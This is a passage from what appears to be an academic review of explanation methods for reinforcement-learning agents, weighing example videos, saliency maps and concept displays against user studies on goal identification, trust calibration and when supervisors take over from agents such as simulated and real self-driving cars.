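Fok and Weld's account of good reliance suits these tasks better than a count of right and wrong answers. They say that people should follow an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, even if it turns out to be wrong that time. A supervisor who allows a sensible lane change has not made a mistake if another driver swerves and causes a collision. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure when they shoot snow. The photographers know from experience, without checking the camera's calculation, that it tends to go wrong in that kind of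 scene.

The sceptical argument is weakest against examples when people can learn about an agent over time. Fok and Weld limit their claim about faithfulness to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. A supervisor who watches the same agent make thousands of decisions has much more opportunity to learn this than someone judging a single decision. A driver who has seen from the prototypes that the car has learned to drive only on dry roads could take over when it starts to snow, without checking any particular action.

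To be as useful as they were in Chen and colleagues' experiment, examples would probably also have to show how the earlier situations turned out. A typical PW-Net prototype shows a picture of a moment and the action it stands for, but not whether that action worked. A short clip of a car having a near miss at a similar junction would be closer to Chen and colleagues' examples. Without the outcome, prototypes would be more like Casolin and colleagues' unlabelled birds, and a driver could see a good match to a familiar bend just as the car was about to take it too fast.

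## Direct comparisons in sequential tasks

Researchers rarely test examples and saliency maps on the same agent, and often do not test their explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents included a user study. In their own Ms. Pacman survey, Towers and colleagues compared the two methods directly, and people did far better with example videos than with saliency maps. But the videos and maps differed in several ways. Another Pac-Man experiment helps separate the effect of choosing good examples from the effect of highlighting parts of the screen.

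### Naming an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a screen from the game with an explanation of how one of the four agents would act there. Participants chose that agent's goal from four options: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life. They answered 16 questions, four with each kind of explanation. Guessing would get 25% right on average.

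The researchers used 20 screens and explained how each of the four agents would act on every screen. All combinations appeared equally often, so the screen alone gave no clue to the goal.

#### How a program finds the example videos

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis, describes how the videos work. The method needs a record of the agent's past play, which lists each screen and the action that the agent took. An encoder E turns every screen into a short list of numbers. For the current screen ô, the program looks for the recorded screen o_i with the most similar numbers:

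i* = arg min_i ‖E(o_i) − E(ô)‖

It then plays the recording from that moment.

Suppose the encoder produced only two numbers per screen and gave (0.2, 0.9) for the current one. A recorded screen at (0.3, 0.8) would be √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, away, and another at (0.9, 0.1) would be √(0.7² + 0.8²), or about 1.06, away. The program would play the video that starts at (0.3, 0.8).

The encoder in the Ms. Pacman survey was part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. It compressed the activity inside the agent's network into 16 numbers, so two screens count as similar if the agent's network responds to them in similar ways. A person may not consider the same screens similar.

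The video also shows only one possible future, because the ghosts may move differently this time. Towers dealt with this in an earlier survey by showing two five-second clips for each screen. To keep the clips from overlapping, the program skipped recorded moments close to the one it had already picked.

#### Results

| Explanation | What it covered | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct |
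|---|---|---|---|
| Example video | What the agent did after a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 |
| Summary of expected rewards, in words and a chart | The next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Sentence stating the next action | The next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| SARFA saliency map | The next action | 22.5% | 5 |

Each percentage comes from 400 answers, so the gap of about 30 points between videos and saliency maps is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the maps, participants scored close to 25%, about what they would have scored by guessing.

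For every goal, the most common answer with a saliency map was wrong. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, 37% of answers were that it was trying to eat dots, and only 16% were right. Towers and colleagues take this as a sign that people consistently misread the maps. The evidence is weaker for the other goals. For example, when the goal was to eat dots, 30% of answers gave the most common wrong goal and 27% gave the right one.

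The videos also worked better for some goals than for others. People recognised the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but recognised the one that ate dots just 40.5%. They often confused the two, perhaps because an agent clearing the maze of dots also passes over the pills.

Participants correctly identified the goal of the agent that was trying to lose a life in just under half of their answers, and most of their wrong answers gave it an ordinary goal. One participant found it hard to tell whether an agent wanted to be caught or was "just a little bit rubbish" at avoiding ghosts. A developer looking for a badly designed reward would have the same difficulty, because a clip of a failure can look much the same whether the agent has the wrong goal or is bad at pursuing the right one.

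People who spent longer on the whole survey were somewhat more accurate (correlation of 0.325). But right and wrong answers took about equally long with the example videos, so people do not seem to have needed to study the videos especially carefully. Right answers took longer only with the next-action sentences (p = 0.029), probably because people had to imagine how the move could serve each goal.

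### Confidence in the answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. When they were confident or very confident, they were right about 57% of the time with example videos and 24% of the time with saliency maps. With saliency maps, they were confident in almost half of their answers, even though those answers were no more accurate than guesses.

The published counts are enough to calculate a d′ for confidence. The calculation is the same as for trust in an agent, except that it compares how often people were confident in their right answers with how often they were confident in their wrong ones.

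| Explanation | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example video | 154 of 213 | 117 of 187 | 0.27 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 66 of 140 | 114 of 260 | 0.08 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 61 of 115 | 159 of 285 | −0.07 |
| SARFA saliency map | 45 of 91 | 143 of 309 | 0.08 |

People who saw example videos were confident in 72% of their right answers and 63% of their wrong ones. They were only slightly better at recognising their own mistakes than people who saw the other explanations. Their confident answers were more often right mainly because their answers were more often right overall. A supervisor with example videos would understand the agent better, but would still have little indication when they had misunderstood it.

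These figures measure how confident people were in their own interpretation of the agent, not how much they trusted it. Someone who is sure that an agent is trying to lose a life should trust it less. Overconfidence still matters for trust, because a person who confidently mistakes that agent for one trying to survive will probably rely on it when they should not.

#### Ratings as a guide to accuracy

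Participants' self-ratings predicted their accuracy poorly. The correlation between a person's average confidence and their accuracy was 0.159, so differences in confidence account for about 2.5% of the variation in accuracy. After using each kind of explanation, participants also rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. They rated the next-action sentences 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the example videos at 3.56, although their accuracy with the sentences was barely above chance. The reward summaries had the lowest rating, at 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy.

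This makes Towers's earlier survey less useful as evidence. In that survey, 26 students rated explanations of agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Example videos averaged 3.5 out of 5, and two kinds of saliency map averaged 2.5. When students compared a video with a map, they preferred the video 63% of the time. But they never had to use the explanations to answer a question with a right answer. The preference percentages are also all close to multiples of one sixth, such as 17%, 50% and 67%, which would be surprising if all 26 students had made every comparison.

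Another study of Pac-Man agents also suggests that people's satisfaction with explanations may not match how well they use them. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested GANterfactual-RL, which redraws a game screen so that the agent would choose a different action. Participants had to identify what mattered most to each of three agents. According to Towers, average scores ranged from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3 across the different explanations, but satisfaction did not vary significantly. The redrawn screens are neither saliency maps nor situations the agent has encountered, so the result is relevant to whether satisfaction ratings are a good way to judge explanations, but not to whether examples work better than saliency maps.

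### Other differences between the videos and the maps

The example videos suited a question about goals because they showed movement and covered a longer stretch of behaviour than the still saliency maps. One participant complained that the heat map was hard to read "without movement or the wider context".

A single action may reveal little about an agent's goal. Towers found that on nine of the 20 screens, agents with different goals had the same best move. This helps explain why the next-action sentences did little better than chance. These sentences covered the same short time span as the saliency maps and led to slightly more correct answers. The maps' poor result may therefore have been due as much to the time span as to the highlighting.

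But a longer view was not enough by itself. The reward summaries looked 40 steps ahead, yet participants who used them answered only 34.9% of questions correctly. Most of their advantage over guessing came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they identified about half the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so they could recognize it by the minus sign. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. For those, they had to work out what the size and timing of the rewards meant, whereas a video directly shows behavior such as Pac-Man chasing a ghost.

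Towers and colleagues did not include a group that saw no explanation. This omission matters more for confidence than for accuracy, because participants might have been just as sure of their answers without any explanation. Their accuracy would have averaged 25% if they had seen only the screen, however well they knew the game, since every screen appeared equally often with each goal.

The survey would have been more informative with a group that saw randomly chosen clips of the agent. An agent has the same goal throughout a game, so almost any few seconds of play could contain clues to it. If random clips had worked as well as clips from similar moments, the benefit would have come from watching the agent play rather than from matching an example to the current screen. The survey is strong evidence that a short video of behaviour helps people name a goal more than a still heat map does,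 but it does not show that the similarity search contributed anything.

Towers also helped invent the example videos and the reward summaries, but not SARFA, and researchers may take more care over their own methods. However, the reward summaries still did poorly, so extra care is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The task also did not require participants to spot failures or predict when they would happen, although Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes acted badly even by the standard of the agents' own goals.

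### Choosing moments and highlighting them

An earlier experiment tested the choice of examples separately from the use of saliency maps. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) divided 133 online participants into four groups, who all watched short videos of Pac-Man agents. The videos showed either important or ordinary moments, with or without a saliency map. Because the maps moved with the game, they covered the same stretch of play as the clips, which removes one of the main problems with the comparison between videos and stills.

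Each video contained five clips, and each clip showed a selected moment with the ten steps before and after it. For the ordinary moments, a program picked steps at random from a recording of 10,000, so common situations came up most often. For the important moments, Huber and colleagues used a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which measures the gap between the agent's values for its best and second-best actions:

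I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − second-highest_a Q(s, a)

The program takes the states with the largest gaps and skips any that are too similar to one it has already chosen. Huang and colleagues identify critical states in a similar way, but they compare the best action with the average. In the earlier example of a car approaching another that is braking hard, the values were 40, −60 and −100, so the gap is 100 by the program's formula and 80 by theirs.

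Huber and colleagues first used the gap between the values of the best and worst moves, but this worked badly in the Atari version of the game. The agents could make nine joystick moves, some of which were interchangeable, such as left and up-left. Some agents hardly ever used certain moves, so their values for those moves could be arbitrarily low. Comparing the two best moves avoids this problem but can miss important moments. If left and up-left would both save Pac-Man from a ghost, their values will be almost equal, and the program will treat the escape as unimportant.

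The three agents had learned from different rewards. One earned the normal game score, another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants did two tasks:

- For each pair of agents, they chose which one should play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the one with the higher average game score. Huber and colleagues used this as a measure of appropriate trust.
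- For each agent, they selected up to three objects that mattered most to its strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones.

| What the group watched | Chose the better agent | Average object score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary moments with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 |
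| Important moments with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

#### The effect of choosing important moments

Among people who saw no saliency maps, those who watched important moments did significantly better at choosing the better agent (p = 0.014) and identifying the objects that mattered (p = 0.008). Among those who saw maps, important moments still led to much higher object scores (p < 0.001), but the difference in choosing agents was small and not significant (p = 0.180).

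The group that watched ordinary moments without maps chose the better agent 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so watching an agent play is not always enough to judge it. This result makes it somewhat less likely that random clips would have done as well as the example videos in the goal survey, although the agents in that survey had goals that differed more.

Earlier research also provides some support for the benefit of important moments. Huber and colleagues describe two experiments by Amir and Amir, with a total of 88 participants, in which similarly selected clips helped people choose the better of two Ms. Pacman agents. Those agents differed in training time, not in rewards, so the method seems to help with more than one kind of difference.

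#### The effect of adding saliency maps

Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. The largest gain was among people who watched ordinary moments. They chose the better agent 65% of the time with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

Maps may also have helped people describe how an agent used what it saw. Among those who watched important moments, written descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without them (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents paid most attention to the area around Pac-Man. Anderson and colleagues found a similarly uncertain benefit when people described an agent's strategy (p = 0.086). Neither result is convincing alone, but both are consistent with Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout study,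 in which maps helped students notice that an agent was using the hint pixels.

However, maps may have made it harder to identify the important objects in ordinary moments, where the average score was 0.73 with maps and 1.50 without them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the score (p = 0.965). A test for harm on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.04. The difference could be due to chance, given how many comparisons they made, but a map of an ordinary moment might well draw attention to objects that have little to do with the agent's strategy.

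Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than one in three explanations for the choice of objects mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer explanations for the choice between agents did. Some participants found the moving green areas hard to follow. In pilot studies, some people preferred agents whose attention was spread across the screen because they thought these agents were considering more information, when the agents had not yet learned what was important.

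The maps came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind Lapuschkin and colleagues' Pinball maps, and they had a weakness too. When Huber and colleagues tested them on the trained networks, the maps reflected what the agents had learned but were largely insensitive to which action an agent was choosing. A method that explains the specific action, as SARFA tries to, might have helped more.

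People who knew more about AI may have found the maps easier to use. Nineteen participants had taken a course in AI or done research on it. Among the nineteen, those who saw important moments averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3 with maps and 1.6 without them. Each group had only four or five of these people, so the difference could easily be chance. It does fit how researchers use saliency maps, as a tool for people who already know how to interpret them.

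#### Examples against maps

No two groups give a pure comparison of examples with saliency maps. The closest comparison is between people who saw important moments without maps and people who saw ordinary moments with maps. The first group chose the better agent only slightly more often (70% versus 65%) but had much higher object scores (2.50 versus 0.73). Huber and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. Well-chosen examples seem to have been much better than maps for understanding what an agent was trying to do, but perhaps no better for deciding which agent to trust.

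Every group watched clips of the agents, so the people with maps also had examples to learn from. Huber and colleagues explain that a group with maps alone was impossible, because each saliency map is for a particular state, which someone has to choose. The same applies to any test of saliency maps on an agent. The maps will probably look useless if researchers choose uninformative moments, while good results with revealing moments may be partly due to the moments themselves.

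As in Huang and colleagues' driving study, people's success at choosing between agents does not show that they could tell when a particular agent would fail. Neither this experiment nor the goal survey measured whether people trusted an agent more in situations it handled well than in those it handled badly.

Huber, André and Amir later worked with Septon on *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which keeps the clips of selected moments but replaces the saliency maps with reward decomposition. This method splits the agent's expected reward by source. For example, a chart might show that an agent expects 6 points from dots and −4 from ghosts if it turns left. This gives the agent's reasons for an action in terms a player can understand, whereas a heat map shows only where on the screen those reasons might lie. Towers reports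 that people identified the agents' priorities about 60% of the time with the best of the four explanations tested, compared with 33% by guessing. Because reward decomposition replaced the maps, this result does not show how well people would have answered the same questions with a map.

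## Whether predicting an agent better leads to acting better

People supervise an agent to get a better result than it would achieve alone. Being able to name an agent's goal or choose the better of two agents helps only if it changes what they do. Most experiments don't test whether it does. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations made them significantly more accurate, but they never had to act on their predictions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses "user performance" to mean the number of prediction questions people answered correctly.

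Gyevnar and Towers view explanations for people who work with agents as an underdeveloped subject. They distinguish oversight, where a person watches or instructs the agent, from support, where the agent helps with the person's own task, and cooperation, where both act in the same environment. The experiments that measured results mostly involved support or cooperation, so they provide only indirect evidence about a driver who oversees a car.

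### Between a prediction and a good result

A driver who knows that a car handles cyclists badly still has to recognise a dangerous case, decide to take over, do so in time and then drive better than the car would have. Suppose a driver foresees 80% of a car's failures, acts in time on 75% of those and makes the right correction 80% of the time, and so prevents 48% of the failures (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80). If an explanation helps the driver foresee 90% of failures, the share prevented rises to 54%. But if reading the explanation also slows the driver down, so that they act in time on only 65% of the failures they foresee, they prevent about 47%, slightly fewer than without the explanation.

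Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, describe the decision to take over formally. In their model, a person can take control at any step for a fixed number of steps, at a cost c. In its simplest form, taking over pays when

R_person − c > R_agent

Here R_person is the expected total reward if the person acts for those steps and the agent then resumes, and R_agent is the expected total if the agent carries on. If R_agent is 60 and the penalty for taking over is 4, a skilled driver with an R_person of 70 gains 6 by taking over, while a nervous driver with an R_person of 62 loses 2, even if both correctly predicted the car was about to drive badly.

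Some predictions also matter much more than others. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that keeps changing lanes for no reason on an empty road. Someone who learned to predict those lane changes could do well on a prediction test without learning when to intervene. A driver could also know that a car is unsafe in snow without being able to predict how it will steer.

### Playing alongside an agent

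The clearest evidence that prediction can improve results comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for each soup they serve. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), 87 people played with two kinds of trained agent in five kitchens. One group saw arrows and icons showing a separate network's predictions of the agent's next three actions, another saw random predictions, and a third saw none. The network predicted about 60% to 87% of actions correctly, depending on the kitchen and the agent. Seeing its predictions significantly raised the team's score in four of the five kitchens, while random predictions did not help.

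The exception was a kitchen where most teams had one player load the pots and the other serve the soup, so their paths hardly crossed. Knowing the agent's next move seems to help mainly when that move affects what the person should do next. The arrows also showed players the prediction directly, whereas people have to infer it from a prototype or heat map.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, found no clear benefit from explanations in the same game. Their agent repeatedly chose one of twelve small tasks, such as fetching an onion, and a lower-level network carried it out. Of the 38 participants, 14 got no explanation, 14 read messages at the bottom of the screen about the agent's current task, and 10 heard the same messages spoken. People with explanations scored 114 on average, compared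 with 125 for those without (p = 0.136). With so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

People with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087), and Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. But they also seem to have started lower. If the scores of 114 with explanations and 125 without are averages over the four games, a straight-line trend puts the groups at about 100 and 118 in the first game, and 128 and 132 in the last. The messages may simply have distracted people at first.

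Participants' comments suggest why the messages had so little effect. One participant was watching the middle of the screen and noticed the text only in the last game. Another complained that the agent kept announcing one task and then doing something else. The messages faithfully reported the task the agent had selected, but the agent selected again at every time step. A faithful explanation of the current decision can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent will do over the next few seconds. This could also limit PW-Net, whose prototypes explain one action at a time. Speed may have mattered too, since this version of the game ran at ten steps per second and the version with arrows ran at five.

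In the building game Minecraft, better prediction did not always lead to better teamwork. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) reports two experiments. In one, a decision tree of the agent's policy helped people predict its near-term behaviour (p < 0.05). In the other, people worked with the agent, and novices did better with simple status messages (p < 0.05) but not with the tree. Experts did worse with explanations, according to Fernandes and Sardinha. The Minecraft researchers had expected that experts might lose more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from understanding the agent. Even so, people at all levels found the agent with the decision tree more trustworthy than one without explanations.

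People also don't always prefer the explanation that best helps them predict. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave 231 people the same policy for a highway car as a decision tree, a computer program or one of two texts. People given the tree answered, on average, over one more of the four prediction questions correctly than people given either text, but participants rated the simplified text as more useful. The study tested prediction without requiring anyone to intervene. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that the critical-states study has the opposite gap, because it asked people about taking control but did not directly test whether they could predict the car's actions.

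### Named concepts in a real car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) used explanations in a real vehicle rather than a simulator in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) extends PW-Net's idea from specific prototypes to named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

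The car's planner is a deep network that turns camera and laser-scanner data into an internal summary of the scene, then uses that summary to produce a path for the car. CW-Net sits between these stages and translates the summary into concepts, which the final stage must use to decide where the car goes. The driver sees the same concepts on a display. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and taught it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the difference in driving capability between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1%. Tomov helped lead the research and works for Motional, which provided the car.

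Vamshi and Yang's objection to concept-based explanations applies here too, because a danger that nobody has named beforehand cannot appear on the display.

#### The traffic cone and the cyclist

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle. This explanation was faithful to the planner's decision, but the driver could see through the windscreen that there was no such vehicle. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make this sort of check easy. A heat map or a prototype of an ordinary stop would have made the check harder.

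In another test, on a private track, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net's explanations showed that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system was braking the car. MIT News and Tomov agree that the emergency system caused the stops, but they explain the planner's error differently. MIT News attributes it to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says the car detected the cyclist but the planner did not base its decisions on this.

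Every example video of the car stopping safely for a cyclist would have supported the driver's mistaken belief. Examples could have exposed the fault only if they showed how close the car came to the cyclist before it braked, or what the planner would have done without the emergency system.

Tomov reports that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing CW-Net's explanation. This is evidence that the driver's behaviour changed in a real vehicle, but it comes from a single case, with no comparison group of drivers who lacked the display. It also does not show that the extra caution improved the outcome. MIT News says a driver with this information could slow down or take manual control sooner, but this benefit was not measured.

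#### The online studies

The researchers also tested CW-Net's explanations online with non-experts, using real driving situations from Las Vegas. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of the car's behavior. However, an explanation that names the real cause nearly gives people the answer, and a correct prediction online does not show that someone would react correctly at the wheel.

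CW-Net's results support the view that a faithful explanation can correct people's beliefs about a real vehicle. They are not evidence that prototypes work better than saliency maps, because MIT News mentions no comparison of CW-Net with saliency maps or examples.

### Working out why an agent failed

A supervisor who notices a failure too late to prevent it may still be able to prevent a repeat. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* tested whether explanations help people find the cause of a failure. Seventy participants watched a robot in a simple game world fail to make coffee. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so common sense was little help. The researchers had trained the robots in unchanging worlds, then moved, blocked or removed an object.

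All participants saw a video and four still images of each failure. One group also saw, beside each still, an image of what the robot would have needed to see to choose the right action. These images came from a reverse world model, which infers the previous state from an action and the state that followed it. Participants then identified what had gone wrong by choosing an object and a description of what had happened to it. There were 16 possible combinations, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

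| What the researchers had changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four cases | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and people with explanations took no longer than the others. The generated images are closer to examples than to saliency maps because each shows a whole situation. But the robots had trained in a world that never changed, so the images may have looked much like that world and let people spot the difference. An ordinary picture of the world before the change might have worked just as well.

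Explanations helped least in absolute terms when the robot had come to depend on an object it did not need. Nearly three-quarters of people who saw explanations still missed that cause. Such dependencies are dangerous for a supervisor because nothing necessary for the task appears to be missing.

The researchers did not test their suggestion that people could use such explanations to control a robot by changing its surroundings. Participants also spent about three and a half minutes on each failure, which is practical for an engineer investigating an accident but too long for a driver trying to prevent one.

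### Driving after watching an agent

In *Learning Racing From an AI Coach*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) measured how 41 novices drove around a race track in a full-motion simulator before and after watching a trained agent drive four laps. Ten received no instruction. The others also got about eight minutes of explanation during two slower laps. Some heard where to position the car, some also heard why, and some heard why while seeing the best path projected on the track.

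The main measure was how far people drove from the racing line, the ideal path around the track. People who heard directions without reasons and people who saw the projected path both moved about 0.3 metres closer to it than the group that only watched, a significant difference in each case. People who heard both directions and reasons did not improve significantly more than the group that only watched, and they tended to find the amount of information overwhelming. However, people who heard directions alone improved their top speed by 9 miles per hour less than the group that only watched.

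The participants who only watched saw four laps of expert driving but ended up further from the racing line than before. This suggests that people can fail to learn what a good example shows if nothing directs their attention to it. Trust in the coach rose among participants overall, and the increase did not differ significantly between groups, so trust ratings would have been of little use for identifying whose driving had improved.

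The study measured how people acted, but they were learning to drive like the agent and did not have to decide when to overrule it. The agent drove close to the ideal line, so copying it was a good strategy, as following Stockfish was in the chess study. Copying would be dangerous for a supervisor who has to catch the agent's mistakes.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can also lead people to reject an agent that is driving well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people three versions of simulated drives, with the same driving but different explanations. In one version, the explanations were accurate. In another, they gave the wrong reason, as when the car braked for a pedestrian but announced that it was braking for a cyclist. In the third, they also gave the wrong action, as when the car braked but announced that it was merging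 right.

| Response | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People thought the car drove worse when its explanations were wrong, even though the driving was the same. Confidence fell further when the falsely announced action would have caused an accident. These results limit the sceptics' claim that explanations mainly persuade, because people reacted strongly to errors they could see. However, the errors may have been more noticeable because everyone saw each drive with all three kinds of explanation.

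Kaufman and colleagues measured participants' opinions and stated preferences but did not let them take control. If drivers behaved as participants said they would, wrong explanations could lead to unnecessary takeovers. But a strange explanation can be a useful warning, as it was when CW-Net's display showed a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The driver needs to know whether the planner has misinterpreted the road or made a sound decision that the explanation describes wrongly. Faithful explanations may therefore matter more for supervising an agent than for checking a single piece of advice.

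### Examples and the decision to take over

Menkes and colleagues came closest to testing whether examples help people intervene at the right moment. They doubted that people could read an explanation of every situation and decide in real time, so they showed them recordings beforehand. Their simulated car used a well-trained policy in three of a highway's four lanes. In the leftmost lane, it used a crude policy built around a single action, either speeding up or slowing down, so a person needed to take over there.

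A program searched for a small set of recordings that would best convey how the car behaved. For each candidate set, it trained a classifier to imitate the car from those recordings alone. It then tested the classifier on other recordings:

score = (1/|D|) Σ log P(a | s)

D is the set of test moments, and P(a | s) is the probability the classifier gave to the car's action a in state s. If the classifier gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the car's actions at two moments, the score would be −0.46. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 would give −1.06. A score closer to 0 means the classifier learned more about the policy from the recordings.

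The 160 participants saw five recordings with either a high or a low score. Then, in each of ten pairs of paused scenes, they chose the scene where they would take control. Five of the pairs had a right answer. People who had seen the high-scoring recordings chose correctly more often (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane. Every question required exactly one takeover, so people could not improve their score by being more suspicious. This makes the result better evidence that people could tell which scenes called for a takeover than the hypothetical takeovers in the critical-states study.

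Even so, choosing between two paused scenes is much easier than supervising a moving car. A driver sees one situation at a time, and usually the right choice is to do nothing. Participants faced no time pressure and never drove, so the study could not show whether their choices would have prevented a crash. Both groups saw examples, so the study shows that some examples prepare people better than others. It does not show that examples work better than saliency maps or no explanation, because it included neither condition.

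An earlier pilot by Menkes and colleagues also showed that examples can mislead. When recordings included collisions, people tended to associate the agent with other scenes that contained collisions, even if its speed and lane changes did not match those scenes. A dramatic example may therefore make people watch for the wrong danger.

No study found so far shows that examples improved people's results with a sequential agent, as opposed to their predictions or stated choices. Saliency maps have one favourable result on joint performance, from the chess study, but that study used separate puzzles instead of a continuous task.

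## Flaws in study design that distort the comparison

The evidence is thin partly because few researchers test explanations of agents on people. Milani and colleagues counted 16 papers out of 74 (22%) that did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which is larger and more recent, reports a similar share, 55 of 238 (23%). The share may be far lower across explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts it at 0.7% for the past decade, after a search that gathered more than 18,000 papers.

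Because there are so few experiments, a flaw in any one of them matters a good deal. Some flaws only add noise, but others bias the result, and in studies of agents that bias often favours example-based explanations.

### Measuring something other than calibration

An average trust score can rise without any improvement in calibration, so studies that rely on averages favour whichever explanation is more reassuring. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* has this problem in its finding that explanations raised trust, but not in its main test, which asked people to find the cause of a failure.

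Gyevnar and Towers warn that self-reports may depend heavily on the wording of a question and on who answers it, and that they show people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it works. Self-reports probably also favour formats that are pleasant to read. Statements about future behaviour are unreliable too, because a participant who says "I would take control" loses nothing if the agent was doing fine. Every takeover in Huang and colleagues' driving study was hypothetical, which probably made all the groups look more willing to intervene than real drivers would be.

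#### Meals, examples and ingredient lists

Researchers often replace the task they care about with an easier proxy task that is supposed to give the same answer. They usually ask people to predict what an AI will do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from this proxy carry over to real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*.

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right 18 times. For half of the photographs, the AI's explanation was a set of four meals that it considered similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Like saliency maps, these lists show what in the picture the AI used.

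In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw the advice alone, and 18 had no AI.

| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
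| Judging the meal: people who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The first experiment alone would have suggested that people trust examples more and that the two formats are equally useful. When people made their own decisions, they trusted the ingredient lists more, but the examples helped them more. They were significantly better at rejecting bad advice with examples (p = 0.01), and the accuracy figures give a d′ of about 1.10 with examples and 0.83 with lists.

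Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but a person judging a meal can skip it and accept the AI's advice. The researchers suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and so relied on the AI. If so, prediction tasks overstate the value of any explanation that people would ignore in practice.

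The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because participants earned $2 for predicting and $5 for deciding, and they were not randomly assigned to the two tasks. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

They also asked 11 people to judge the meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, which matches the prediction experiment better than the decision experiment. Having to talk about the explanations seems to have made people study them. Chen and colleagues' success with examples also came from people thinking aloud, so this adds to the doubt about that result.

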